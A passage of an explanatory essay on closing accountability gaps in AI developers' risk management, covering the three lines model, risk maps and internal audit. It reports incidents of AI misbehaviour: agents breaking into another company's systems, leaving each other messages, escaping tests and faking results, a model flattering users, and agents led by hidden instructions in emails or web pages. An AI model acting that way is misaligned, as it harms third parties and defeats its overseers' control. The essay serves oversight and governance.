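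The government also had problems with ownership. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. That day, a member of the minister's staff asked the agency's security chief whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had focused on verifying and fixing the problem. The staffer suggested contacting the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

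OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It is also reviewing agents' test runs back to November 2025. An email among the released documents mentions news reports of deadlines for public disclosure, six business days for incidents that are ready and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. A deadline makes a late notification easier to notice, but only if someone is watching the date. Australia is considering making such reports mandatory.

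### Are gaps rare or minor?

A developer could reply that five incidents in about 17 months is not many for an industry with hundreds of millions of users. This is a version of the objection that gaps are rare or minor, which Schuett answers by pointing to the AI Incident Database.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) reports that the database had grown to more than 300 incidents by late 2022, with a backlog of "issues", which are reports of potential harm that didn't meet its criteria for an incident. Entries don't have to identify who was supposed to prevent the harm, and they aren't a representative sample. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that such databases are voluntary and use different definitions, and it cites earlier research that found a lack of incentives for disclosure. A large number of entries could reflect frequent harm,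 or just widespread use and diligent reporting.

More recent evidence is more relevant but has the same weakness. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that agents misbehave fairly often, but they would count against the objection only if someone checked whether the risk in each case had a capable owner. Schuett knew of no public data of this kind. The five cases add a few details he didn't have, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

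The claim that gaps concern only minor risks is easier to test, because a single serious case would refute it. The Hugging Face breach comes close to doing so. Cyberattacks are among the severe risks that OpenAI checks for before it releases its most advanced models, and the company had security monitoring and an incident response team, yet its agents broke into another company's live systems. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident. The main cause may still have been technical, and the agents might have broken into OpenAI's own service however clearly the company had divided the work. But clearer ownership would have made the whole sequence less likely, because staff who understood the warnings in May or June could have stopped the evaluation.

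Schuett discusses a related objection, that companies already manage risk better when more is at stake, for instance by assessing new models extensively before release. He accepts that this may be true in obvious cases but would not rely on it in less obvious ones. The GPT-4o update supports his caution. OpenAI had extensive procedures for widely recognised dangers such as biological weapons, but by its own account its review of general model behaviour was less robust and formal. The company came to see a chatbot's personality as a safety problem after people had begun asking the chatbot for deeply personal advice.

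### Hindsight and missing successes

Hindsight makes the warnings in these accounts seem clearer than they were at the time. The testers who said GPT-4o felt slightly off now seem to have noticed the problem. But we can't judge whether OpenAI was unreasonable to overrule them without knowing how often testers had said the same about updates that turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI doesn't report. Similarly, the team that saw the message board in May was looking at a few strange events among an enormous number of agent runs.

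OpenAI writes in its August technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same month it writes that they "should have". The stronger wording implies that somebody had a duty to respond, but OpenAI doesn't name that person in either document.

Hindsight can also make remedies look more effective than they are. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during its investigation, the company improved its monitors specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident, so it is unsurprising that they can now recognise it, and they may do worse with the next one.

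After almost any accident, one can say that somebody should have owned the risk. That claim is informative only if it rests on facts from before the accident, such as whether a particular person had the task, knew about the danger and could stop the work. By this standard, the Hugging Face case is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI has described what the leaders of the response didn't know in early July. The Meta case is weak evidence because the reports show which departments approved the rules but not what each was supposed to check.

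A sample that contains only failures also can't show whether missing ownership makes failure more likely. Suppose that developers carry out 1,000 launches, 200 of which have no clear risk owner, and that 5% of launches go badly whether or not there is an owner. Someone who studies only the 50 failures will find 10 convincing stories about missing ownership, even though ownership made no difference. If 15% of the launches without an owner had failed, compared with 5% of the others, there would be 30 such stories, and missing ownership would have had a real effect. Telling these situations apart requires counting how many of the successful launches had no owner either.

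How incidents become public also distorts the sample. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, while Meta's rules became public because Reuters obtained them. A developer that never searches will seem to have fewer gaps than one that does. Several victims didn't notice the intrusions themselves, so some incidents probably remain unknown even to the people they harmed.

METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It asks for access to the models and their training data, which would help explain why an agent misbehaved. To find out whether a gap in coverage contributed, investigators would also need on-call schedules, messages between teams and the names of the people who could have stopped the run.

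## How does the three lines model divide responsibility for AI risks?

Outsiders can't tell who was supposed to prevent most of the incidents described above, and staff at the companies may not always have known either. The three lines model assigns this responsibility in advance. The first line is the managers who build and run a product, and they own the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in risk and law, who support and challenge those managers. The third line is internal auditors, who are independent of management and check how well the other two lines do their jobs.

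### From bank supervision to internal auditing

Nobody seems to know who invented the three lines model. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) call its origins opaque in *Three Lines of Defence*, and Schuett lists theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. In 1999, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed a similar way of overseeing risk. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl.

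*Op risk still at an early stage, says FSA* reports that the FSA reviewed how 22 British financial firms handled operational risk, the risk of losses from failures in a firm's own processes, staff or systems. The FSA found many firms using a "three lines of defence" approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by Protecht, which sells risk management software. So the model was common practice before regulators promoted it, but Davies and Zhivitskaya still described its effectiveness as untested 15 years later.

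Regulators began recommending the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which was caused partly by failures of risk management. In 2010 two European associations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, published a diagram of the model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international association, adapted the diagram in 2013, and its version became the best known. Compliance Week's *IIA's 'Three Lines of Defense' updated to stress collaboration* summarises the original lines as risk owners and managers, risk control and compliance, and risk assurance. Some supervisors have made the model compulsory. The Central Bank of the UAE, for example, requires banks to use it for operational risk.

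In July 2020 the IIA dropped "defence" from the model's name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). The new version also placed the first two lines inside management.

The IIA last revised the model on 8 July 2026, in a *Statement of Position* written mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure and says more about coordination, overlapping duties and safeguards for independence. Protecht also finds no material change. The revision therefore hardly affects Schuett's proposal, which builds on the 2020 version.

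### Who reports to whom

The 2020 model has four actors. The board answers to stakeholders, such as shareholders, customers and the public, for overseeing the organisation. It decides how much risk to allow, and gives management the authority and resources to pursue the organisation's goals. Management includes both the first and second lines. Internal audit tells the board whether management's arrangements work. External assurance providers, such as outside auditors, carry out further checks when the law requires them or when the board or management asks.

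Managers report to the board on results and risks, usually through the chief executive. A chief risk officer may also report to the board directly, and some regulators require this. But the IIA holds that second line roles are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenges are part of how managers make decisions.

Internal audit has stronger protection. The board hires and dismisses its head, approves and funds its plan, and can meet its head in private. In return, auditors must not make management's decisions. If they have recently run part of the risk process, a qualified outsider has to check that part, since they would otherwise be judging their own work.

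In its paper, the IIA describes the three lines as roles that people perform at the same time, rather than barriers that a product passes one after another. One person may hold both first and second line roles. In its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, asked the IIA to preserve that flexibility. It also warned that internal auditors who take on second line work may make roles less clear.

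In the email case, the product team treated the safety team's role as a barrier that the feature had already passed. Under the three lines model, the product manager would own the risk of hidden instructions before, during and after the safety team's tests, because the IIA leaves responsibility for managing risk with the first line even when a separate second line exists.

### How Schuett applies the model to AI developers

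The table below condenses the roles that Schuett proposes for an AI company.

| Line | Who belongs to it | Main tasks | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, the managers above them, and one executive at the top | Find, estimate and reduce the risks of their own work; comply with the law | To the board, on risks and results |
| Second | A risk team under a chief risk officer; a legal and compliance team | Give expert support; monitor and challenge the first line | The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee |
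| Third | An internal audit team under a chief audit executive | Check whether the work of the other two lines is adequate and effective | To the board's audit committee |

The first line has several levels of responsibility. Managers of broader areas, such as gaming products or reinforcement learning (training models through rewards), are above the leads of single projects and products, and the executive in charge of product development or research is at the top. A manager higher up could own a risk that nobody below them sees in full. In the GPT-4o update, for instance, each change looked beneficial by itself, and a manager responsible for the entire model could have been accountable for the changes' combined effect.

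Schuett warns against splitting final responsibility between executives. The problem is clearest when a harm has causes in both research and product. Suppose the chief technology officer answers for products and the chief scientific officer for models. An agent pays a fraudster because the model followed instructions on a web page and the product allowed it to open that page and send money. Each executive can truthfully say that the other's side could have prevented the payment, and neither can order changes on both sides. A single executive responsible for both would have to choose a fix and could not blame the other side.

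Schuett's proposal doesn't fully solve this problem, because his sample organisation chart includes both officers and he names each as a possible holder of final responsibility. A company that employs both would have to pick one or leave the matter with the chief executive. A single owner also has drawbacks. One executive may lack the time or knowledge to manage every risk, and an executive whose main job is launching products has a reason to play risks down, which is partly why the company needs a second line.

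The risk team in the second line writes procedures, trains staff and advises on specific problems. It may also track measures such as the number of incidents or the share of staff who have completed training. These measures need careful interpretation, because a fall in reported incidents could mean that fewer happened or that people stopped reporting them.

Schuett makes the chief risk officer the single point of accountability for the risk management process, while an executive in the first line remains the final owner of the risks themselves. If an agent leaks users' files, the first-line executive has to answer for the leak, and the chief risk officer has to explain why the company's process didn't catch the problem. A developer would benefit from putting this division in writing, because product managers may otherwise assume that the chief risk officer owns their risks, which would repeat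 the misunderstanding in the email case.

#### Lawyers, safety researchers and ethicists

Schuett puts company lawyers in the first line if they decide whether a product complies, and in the second if they only advise. A second-line lawyer who concludes that an AI agent would break French consumer law writes an opinion, and the product manager decides what to do. If she were in the first line, she could hold back the French launch herself and would be accountable if the company broke the law anyway.

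Others have sorted staff by department. According to the blog RAAS Consulting (2016), the Basel Committee's 2012 guidance put legal staff in the second line, along with human resources, finance, operations and technology. The IIA's 2020 paper instead counts support functions such as human resources as first line. Schuett's test is more useful for finding gaps because it depends on who can decide, which can't be inferred from a department's name.

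Technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams are harder to assign to one line. Schuett thinks they could take on second line duties and suggests workshops to prepare them, but he concludes that companies should arguably avoid giving them these duties. His chart lists as an example of a research leader the head of alignment, who leads research on making models do what people intend. That would put at least some safety researchers in the first line.

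Responsibility is hard to divide partly because safety teams often do two kinds of work. A team may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then assess whether the refusals are good enough for release. The training is first line work because it reduces a risk. The second line should challenge that work by assessing the result, but here the team would be assessing its own work.

Banks have also had trouble assigning some roles to a line. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that banks could easily place a bond trader or an internal auditor but were less sure about information security, or about risk specialists who sit with a particular business unit. One response is to add an intermediate line, with a name such as "1.5" or "1B". FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a review by a standards body for financial markets, urges care with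 such lines because they can dilute or fragment responsibility.

An AI developer could assign tasks, rather than whole teams, to the lines, so that its safety team would not need a new line of its own. This fits the IIA's view that lines are roles. Researchers who trained a model to refuse requests would be in the first line for that model, and colleagues who had no part in the training would assess it. A small company may not have enough specialists to do this. A researcher's role could also change with each model, so the company would have to keep a record of who held which role.

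### One release through the three lines

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that pays household bills. The agent reads invoices in a user's email, looks up the companies that sent them and transfers the money.

The product manager, in the first line, lists what could go wrong, including a forged invoice with hidden instructions. Her team sends the agent 1,000 forged invoices, and it pays 40 of them. Engineers then add a rule that the user must confirm any payment to a new account, and when the team repeats the test, the agent pays three. The manager wants to launch, but company policy allows only the chief technology officer to accept a risk of users losing money, so she takes the results to him.

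A risk specialist in the second line has followed the project from the start. She notices that all the forged invoices were in English and asks who will watch for fraud after the launch. The product team had expected the payments team to do it, but the payments team monitors only card transactions, so nobody was going to watch the agent's bank transfers. The product manager takes on the job and finds an engineer to do the daily work. A company lawyer writes an opinion on when users could claim refunds.

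In this company neither the specialist nor the lawyer can approve or forbid the launch. If the chief technology officer wants to go ahead without testing other languages, the chief risk officer can raise an objection with the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Otherwise the chief technology officer decides and answers for the result. Protecht describes the division similarly: the first line makes decisions, the second improves their quality and the third gives assurance about the decision-making process.

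The internal auditors don't vote on the launch, because they couldn't judge a decision independently after helping to make it. They might instead review the company's last 12 releases. Suppose they find that in three cases engineers changed the model after the final tests and nobody repeated the tests. The head of audit reports this to the board's audit committee, and the board presses the executives to require a new test after every late change. That helps the next release but comes too late for the three already public. Schuett would also allow the third line to commission mock attacks before deployment, which could catch some problems sooner.

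The example goes well because the risk specialist asked a question that the product manager had missed. It could have gone worse with the same chart if the product manager had tested less carefully because she knew a specialist would look at the results. Sagan described this as social shirking.

### Would the model find and close gaps?

Schuett argues that the model can close gaps in risk coverage because it helps a company assign and coordinate duties systematically. The people closest to a risk are responsible for it, so two teams are less likely to leave it to each other. The second line provides expertise to risk owners who would struggle to manage their risks alone. Internal auditors assess the whole arrangement, including whether any risks lack coverage.

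This is fairly convincing for a risk that belongs to one product, like the forged invoices, but less so for the diffuse risks that Schuett gives as an example of a blind spot. Suppose a developer's tutoring, search and writing products together lead students to stop checking what they read. Each product manager can correctly say that their own product contributes only a little, and nobody is clearly closest to the risk. The risk team may notice the pattern because it looks across products. But as the second line, its job is to support owners, so an executive would still have to appoint one.

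Coordination also takes continuing effort. Holden (2021), in *Three lines of defence*, quotes a warning that dealings between risk and control groups can become an "ongoing debate about whose job it is" to do particular tasks. In its auditing standards, the IIA tells heads of audit to coordinate with other assurance providers, partly because this highlights gaps in coverage. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 professionals in which only 9% reported a mature effort to integrate assurance work.

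In the Hugging Face breach, the leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know about the agents' message board, which two other groups of staff had already noticed. Under the three lines model, a second line that collected reports from across the company could have put these observations together. Someone there would still have had to realise that agents leaving each other messages was important.

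Schuett argues that the three lines model and staff who are able and willing to look for gaps are both necessary, and that neither is sufficient alone. He is responding to the objection that the staff matter much more than the model. He thinks the two can be enough together, though other factors, such as information sharing between departments, may also play a role.

Good staff and good structure may each achieve little without the other, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose staff notice 80% of gaps, but only 30% of those reach somebody with the authority to act, who always closes them. The company then closes 24% of its gaps. If clear ownership and reporting raise the 30% to 90%, it closes 72%. With the same ownership and reporting but staff who notice only 10% of gaps, it closes 9%.

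The bystander experiment and the interviews with technology workers lend some support to Schuett's reply. In both, people cared about a problem, but their situation kept many from acting on it effectively.

Experience in finance gives some support to the objection. FMSB concludes that a poor culture undermines even high-quality frameworks and procedures. Clive Adamson, then director of supervision at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, supported a strong three lines model in a 2014 speech quoted in the journal article *Three lines of defence*, but he thought firms' conduct was more a matter of business model and culture and belonged firmly in the first line. A risk team can't easily make up for product managers who don't want to hear about problems.

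Schuett goes too far in calling the model necessary. At a developer with 15 employees, capable people who talk every day might find most gaps without any formal lines. He needs only to claim that the model makes a company more likely to notice gaps, which is close to his own conclusion that it would plausibly uncover some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed. He also acknowledges that his discussion is theoretical because robust evidence is lacking.

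### One owner for each area of risk

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes a simpler approach. According to the commentary, financial institutions assign each type of risk to one person, who is responsible for keeping up with new threats. One person might handle investment risk and another liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash. These people meet regularly as a committee to discuss emerging threats and share ideas.

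The commentary recommends the same for AI, with separate owners for areas such as national security, discrimination, malware, defence and unemployment. It uses finance as its example because financial risks, like AI risks, are varied and change quickly. A trading floor can lose millions in seconds, whereas the technology in a nuclear power plant changes slowly. Regular meetings should help the owners respond faster to new threats.

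This committee would divide risks by subject, while Schuett's first line divides them by product or research project. Dividing by subject is better for diffuse risks such as unemployment, because the risk's owner would consider the combined effects of all the company's products, which no product manager has much reason to do. Dividing by product works better for the bill-paying agent, because the danger depends on details such as which accounts it can reach and when it must ask for confirmation.

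A list of subjects can also have gaps. The commentary's example areas show how this could happen. Malware can threaten national security, so two owners might each leave the same attack to the other. The committee could settle this in a few minutes if someone raised it. A subject missing from the list has no owner, and a developer writing its list in 2024 could easily have left out chatbots that flatter their users.

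The commentary also leaves unclear how much power these owners would have. It makes them responsible for staying informed about threats but doesn't say whether they could delay a launch. If they couldn't, they would be advisers rather than risk owners in ISO's sense.

The committee also doesn't include anyone whose job is to check the risk owners. If the owners all rely on the same flawed test, it may take an outsider to find the mistake. The commentary separately recommends internal and external audits, so the committee is evidently not meant to replace independent checks.

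A small developer without a chief risk officer or an audit team would find half a dozen risk owners and a monthly meeting much easier to set up than three full lines. A larger company could use both schemes, with product managers owning the risks of their products and the committee's members looking for risks that span several products. It would then need to decide who has final authority where their responsibilities overlap, for example if the malware owner wanted to delay a coding agent that its product manager considered safe.

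## How can a developer map its risks to owners and find the gaps?

A developer can look for gaps by writing each risk it knows about next to the person who owns it, then finding out whether that person could do anything about it. British banks have to keep a somewhat similar map of their senior managers' responsibilities. At an AI developer, the work could go as follows:

1. List the risks, including those that arise inside the company or at a contractor.
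2. Name one person who is accountable for each risk.
3. Check that this person can stop or change the work that creates the risk, and has the expertise, information and time to manage it.
4. Name a challenger from another team, who questions the owner's decisions.
5. Record when somebody independent of the owner last checked the controls, and on which version of the model.

The list in step 1 should describe events rather than topics. "Privacy" concerns much of the company, so its owner is unclear. An event such as "a stranger's email makes the assistant forward a user's files" can be traced to a particular feature, test and manager. Schuett suggests finding risks through published taxonomies, incident databases and scenario exercises. He warns against relying on a single taxonomy, since anything its compilers left out will also be missing from the company's list.

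For step 2, whoever draws the map could ask each team separately which risks it manages and which it leaves to others. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Five steps to create an assurance map*, guidance from a British professional body, mentions this method but warns that the answers may be inconsistent. Those inconsistencies are useful for finding gaps. In the email case, the safety team would have written that the product team tests finished features, and the product team would have written that the safety team had tested the model. Anyone who read the two answers together would have seen the gap.

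Step 3 requires evidence, because a manager who is asked "Do you have the authority?" will usually say yes. The risk team could ask when the owner last postponed something, or send a practice alert on a Saturday night and see how long it takes to reach the owner. Whether the owner has enough time is easier to check. An owner with 12 risks and half a day a week to spend on them has about 20 minutes a week for each.

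The challenger in step 4 can object and take the objection to someone more senior, but is not accountable for the result. Otherwise the risk would have two owners. Step 5 requires the model version because a date can be misleading. In the earlier handover example, the safety team's March report would still have looked recent in May, even though the model had changed since then.

### Registers, matrices and assurance maps

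Companies often keep some of this information in a risk register, a list of risks that usually includes an estimate of how likely and how harmful each one is, a planned response and an owner. Registers make risks visible to executives, but people can fill them in without acting on the risks.

*Bridging the Risk Gap* (Hall, 2014) examined 26 serious incidents in 19 information systems projects that had all followed standard risk management procedures. Project managers and engineers named 208 risks that had contributed to the incidents, and said 204 of them had been knowable beforehand. The project teams never identified 12 of the 204, dropped another 34 without assessing them properly, and did nothing about 44 more that they had assessed. In total, they failed to manage 90 of the knowable risks, or 44%.

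Some managers played problems down to seem competent, and others saw no need to respond to something that hadn't happened yet. Other managers owned risks but were unable to act on them. They believed they lacked the power or resources to respond, and often received those resources after the incident. One manager said people thought they were managing risk "as long as people feel there is a risk register somewhere".

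The study selected projects that had gone wrong, and hindsight may have inflated the number of knowable risks, so the 44% is not an estimate for projects in general.

Drummond (2011), in *MIS and Illusions of Control*, argues that registers can give managers an illusion of control, because managers mistake the list for reality. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, defended registers as an effective tool in the same issue of the journal. Hall's figures partly support both views. The projects' formal procedures had identified 94% of the knowable risks, but listing a risk did not ensure that anybody would deal with it.

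A responsibility matrix lists tasks in rows and people or roles in columns. The usual version is RACI, which stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible person does the work and the accountable person answers for it. The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* recommends checking that every task has exactly one accountable role. This check takes a few minutes and finds both gaps and overlaps. The Project Management Institute's *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026) says that redrawing the matrix won't help if two departments claim the same task or both avoid it. Someone senior has to decide who owns the task, preferably before an incident forces the decision.

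AI agents can appear in a matrix too. The Project Management Institute would let an agent be responsible for limited tasks, such as drafting a report, but never accountable. If the agent does something unexpected, the matter should go to the person accountable for the process it was helping with. Otherwise everyone may assume the AI team is dealing with it.

The gaps a matrix can reveal depend on its rows. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends naming owners for model design, care of data, validation, deployment approval, operation, independent audit, incident response, redress for users and notifying regulators. A developer that filled in all nine rows might still have nobody responsible for telling another company that an agent had broken into its systems, because that company is neither a user nor a regulator.

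A matrix also records who is accountable, but not whether they can do the job. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorted 226 published tools for responsible AI by who they were for and which stage of development they addressed. Most were for designers and developers working on data, modelling and testing, and few were for company leaders or for deployment. An executive accountable for a deployment decision may therefore find few tools to help with it. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even counting hypothetical case studies as evidence.

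An assurance map records who checks each risk. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Assurance mapping* describes a column for each of the three lines, with a possible fourth for outsiders such as regulators. Even a reader who knows nothing about the company can ask why one risk gets so much checking and another so little. The institute says the map also shows excessive reliance on internal audit, and that auditors must be confident in the quality of other people's checks before relying on them.

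An assurance map is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Three marks in one row of the map could represent three careful investigations or three teams running the same set of test questions. A risk can also have several checkers but no owner, in which case they all report a weakness that nobody is required to fix.

The five-step procedure combines the register's list of risks, the matrix's rule of one accountable person, and the assurance map's record of checks. Its most important addition is a test of whether the owner can act, which a company could omit from all three documents without anyone noticing.

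### Three ways to find missing risks

All of these documents depend on a good list of risks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three ways for developers to search for gaps, all borrowed from cybersecurity.

One way to find gaps is to go through the functions that an organisation has to perform. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists four. An organisation should build a culture of risk management ("govern"), understand the context and its risks ("map"), assess those risks ("measure") and act on them ("manage"). Each function has many subcategories, and a developer can ask who does each one.

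Ee and colleagues tried this on seven commitments that leading AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The commitments covered "map" and "measure" fairly well, because they included a lot of testing and research, but largely left out "manage". The companies had promised to test their models but had not tied the results to deployment decisions, so a company could have kept its promise by running a test and ignoring the result. The commitments also left out several parts of "govern", including accountability from leadership.

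The exercise also revealed a gap in the NIST framework. One commitment, to protect model weights from hackers and insiders, did not fit any of the framework's subcategories, so Ee and colleagues had to use NIST's separate cybersecurity framework. A developer that used only the AI framework might have overlooked theft of its models.

Another way to map risks is to follow a model through its life. The report divides this into six phases: planning and design, data collection, training, evaluation, staged deployment, and operation with monitoring. The White House commitments mostly covered the later phases and included little on preventing problems during planning, data collection or training. Following the phases helps a developer find risks that are missed when work passes between teams, because it can ask at each boundary what the next team needs to know. It is less useful for finding duties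 that belong to no particular phase, such as guarding against a disloyal employee. The six phases also don't separately cover a developer's own use of its models before release, which is when the agents in the Hugging Face breach did their damage.

In the last approach, a developer lists the methods that attackers use, or that research suggests they could use, and asks who is defending against each. MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. Ee and colleagues would add methods for using AI to attack others. They limited their analysis to the other two approaches because there was too little material for this one.

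A list of attacks reveals gaps only if someone matches each attack with a defence. In a 2020 survey cited by Ee and colleagues, 57% of respondents found ATT&CK, MITRE's older database of ordinary cyberattacks, useful for identifying gaps in their security tools. A list of attacks will also miss harms that have no attacker, such as GPT-4o flattering its users.

Ee and colleagues recommend beginning with functions, mainly because that approach has the most guidance. This is a sensible reason, but it doesn't mean that the approach finds the most gaps. Their analysis also covers only public promises, so the companies may already have been doing things that are missing from it.

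### A worked example

Suppose a developer has searched in all three ways and found eight risks. It weights each by its share of the total danger, so the weights sum to 100. The developer and the figures are invented, but several of the gaps resemble real incidents.

| Risk | Weight | What the developer finds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 30 | One owner, who can hold back a release | Covered |
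| Cyber misuse by customers | 20 | One owner, who can restrict access | Covered |
| Theft of model weights | 5 | One owner, who can shut down systems | Covered |
| Agents exceeding their permissions in internal use | 15 | Two teams claim it | Unclear owner |
| Accidents in contractor-run tests | 10 | No name | No owner |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | 10 | No name | No owner |
| Unlawful training data | 5 | Legal owns it but cannot stop a training run | Owner unable to act |
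| Outside victims not notified | 5 | Policy owns it but does not hear about incidents | Owner unable to act |

Three of the eight risks are covered, and they account for 55 of the 100 points. The weighted figure is higher than three-eighths because this developer has concentrated on the most severe risks. The weighted figure is also harder to manipulate. Splitting biological weapons into separate rows for viruses, bacteria and toxins would raise the count from three of eight to five of ten, but the covered risks would still total 55 points.

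The University of Essex's check that each row has exactly one accountable role would give a score of 65. The extra ten points come from risks that the legal and policy teams have accepted but can't manage.

Naming owners could close at most 35 more points. Of these, 15 come from the agents that two teams claim, and 20 from the two risks without an owner. The agent risk may be the easiest to assign, because both teams already know about it and an executive only has to choose between them. The other two require finding people with time for more work.

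The 35 points are a maximum because a new owner may be unable to act. Suppose the company puts an engineer in charge of contractor-run tests, but the contract doesn't allow her to inspect the contractor's machines. The row now has a named owner, but its ten points are still uncovered, so naming owners has brought the company to 80 points instead of 90.

The last ten points need authority or information. The policy team's problem may be easy to solve by adding its head to the list of people who receive incident alerts. The legal team's problem is harder. The company could allow its lawyers to stop a training run, or make the head of training the owner and a lawyer the challenger. The head of training can already stop a run but has more reason to let it continue, so under the second option the lawyer should be able to take an objection to the chief executive.

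A score of 100 would mean that every listed risk had an owner able to act, but the controls might still not work, and the company might not have prevented all the harm. The weights are also judgements, and people who set them for their own risks may be tempted to give more weight to those they already manage well.

### Risks that are not on the list

A risk that is missing from the list has no effect on the score. Suppose nobody at this developer has considered that agents in separate tests might leave each other messages and work together. If this risk deserved a weight of 25, the true total would be 125 points, and the developer would be covering 55 of them, or 44%. After it had fixed every gap in the table, the map would show 100% coverage, but the real figure would be 80%.

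Managers have an incentive to leave risks off the list if the board judges them by the score. Adding the missing risk lowers coverage from 55% to 44%, although the company is no less safe. The board could also ask how many new risks were found, and become suspicious if a year passes without any.

In Hall's study, only 12 of the 90 risks that the projects failed to manage were ones they had not identified. AI developers may be worse at identifying risks, because a new model can do things that no earlier model could, whereas many of the projects' managers had seen similar problems before. Several remedies could help, although there is little direct evidence of how well they work at AI developers.

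One way to find unknown risks is open-ended testing. Testers get access to the model and time to look for whatever seems worrying, whereas in an ordinary evaluation they check whether the model will do something on a list. Schuett gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had outside experts examine for possible misuse before its release. Outside ratings of developers' safety policies also cover how developers search for unknown risks.

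However, people who test a model are unlikely to discover problems in the company around it, such as a policy team that doesn't hear about incidents. A scenario exercise might reveal them. Managers could imagine that an agent has broken into a hospital's computers on a Friday night, and then each say whom they would call. If three of them name a colleague who has left the company, they have found a gap. Hall recommends scenario planning because it makes managers think beyond familiar and easily measured risks, but the study didn't test whether it works.

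Developers can also find new risks in reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In 1961, an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Ee and colleagues recount that three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed or were out of action, and the last one prevented an explosion. A record of nuclear explosions would omit this event, though the bomb's designers could learn a great deal from it.

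OpenAI had something like a near miss when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in May 2026. A report of such an event is useful only if it reaches the person who keeps the map, who can find the row it belongs to or add one if none exists. Staff also need to know that they won't be punished for reporting their own mistakes. If they send hundreds of reports a week, someone will have to sort them, or the important ones will go unread.

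A new risk still needs an owner. The company could appoint a default owner, an executive who owns every new risk until somebody else accepts it. Employees could then report an unowned risk without ending up in charge of it. The default owner would need the power to pause work while the company decides what to do.

This arrangement could fail if other managers leave all their awkward risks with the default owner, who would soon have too little time for any of them. It would help to set a deadline, such as requiring the chief executive to assign any risk that no one has accepted within ten working days. The board could also ask how many risks the default owner holds, since a number that keeps growing would suggest that other managers are avoiding risks they should own.

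### When to redraw the map

An annual review is too slow for an AI developer. AI Frontiers points out that a new model arrives every few months and can quickly make earlier risk calculations obsolete. The Project Management Institute advises project managers to update their analysis of the people involved at every phase, and whenever roles or priorities change. A developer could apply the same rule to its map of risks and owners.

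When a company adds a model, tool or contractor, it should look for new risks and repeat the relevant checks. If an agent that could only read email gains the ability to send it, the owner's last independent check may no longer be a good guide to the risk. After a reorganisation or a resignation, the company should check whether each owner is still there and can still act. A matrix that lists job titles can hide a departure, because "head of safeguards" stays in its row even when nobody holds the post. After an incident or a near miss, the company should do both reviews.

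Most of these updates can be small. When an owner resigns, the company could mark that person's risks as unowned on their last working day and pass them to the default owner, without reviewing the rest of the map. A map with 30 well-chosen rows is also easier to keep accurate than one with 400, which staff might update by copying last quarter's answers.

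## How can internal audit find gaps that other teams miss?

People who map risks to owners can include their own mistakes in the map. If a product manager wrongly believes that the security team monitors an AI agent, she will list the security team as the owner, and the map will look complete. Internal auditors don't own any of these risks, so they have less reason to accept her answer. They can ask the security team for its alerts about the agent and discover that it has never received any.

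### What sets internal audit apart

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) uses "internal audit" to mean the independent third line that reports to the board. People often use the term more broadly, for any check a company carries out on itself.

A safety team reviewing its own work asks whether it tested a model properly, and an outside evaluator usually asks what the model can do. Internal auditors ask how the company chose its tests, who read the results and whether that person could have stopped the launch. In the email case, they could have asked the product team for its test results on hidden instructions and learned that it had none.

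Internal audit gives the board a source of information besides the executives. The chief risk officer reports how large the company's risks are, and the head of audit tells the board how far it can trust that report. Schuett mentions that OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information, but admits it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

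Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's own tests can mislead it. The developer may never have tested for a certain ability, or the model may behave differently outside the laboratory. The people who interpret the results often built the model and want to release it. A future model might also hide what it can do. Auditors could examine how the developer decides what to test and sit in on the meetings where staff discuss worrying results.

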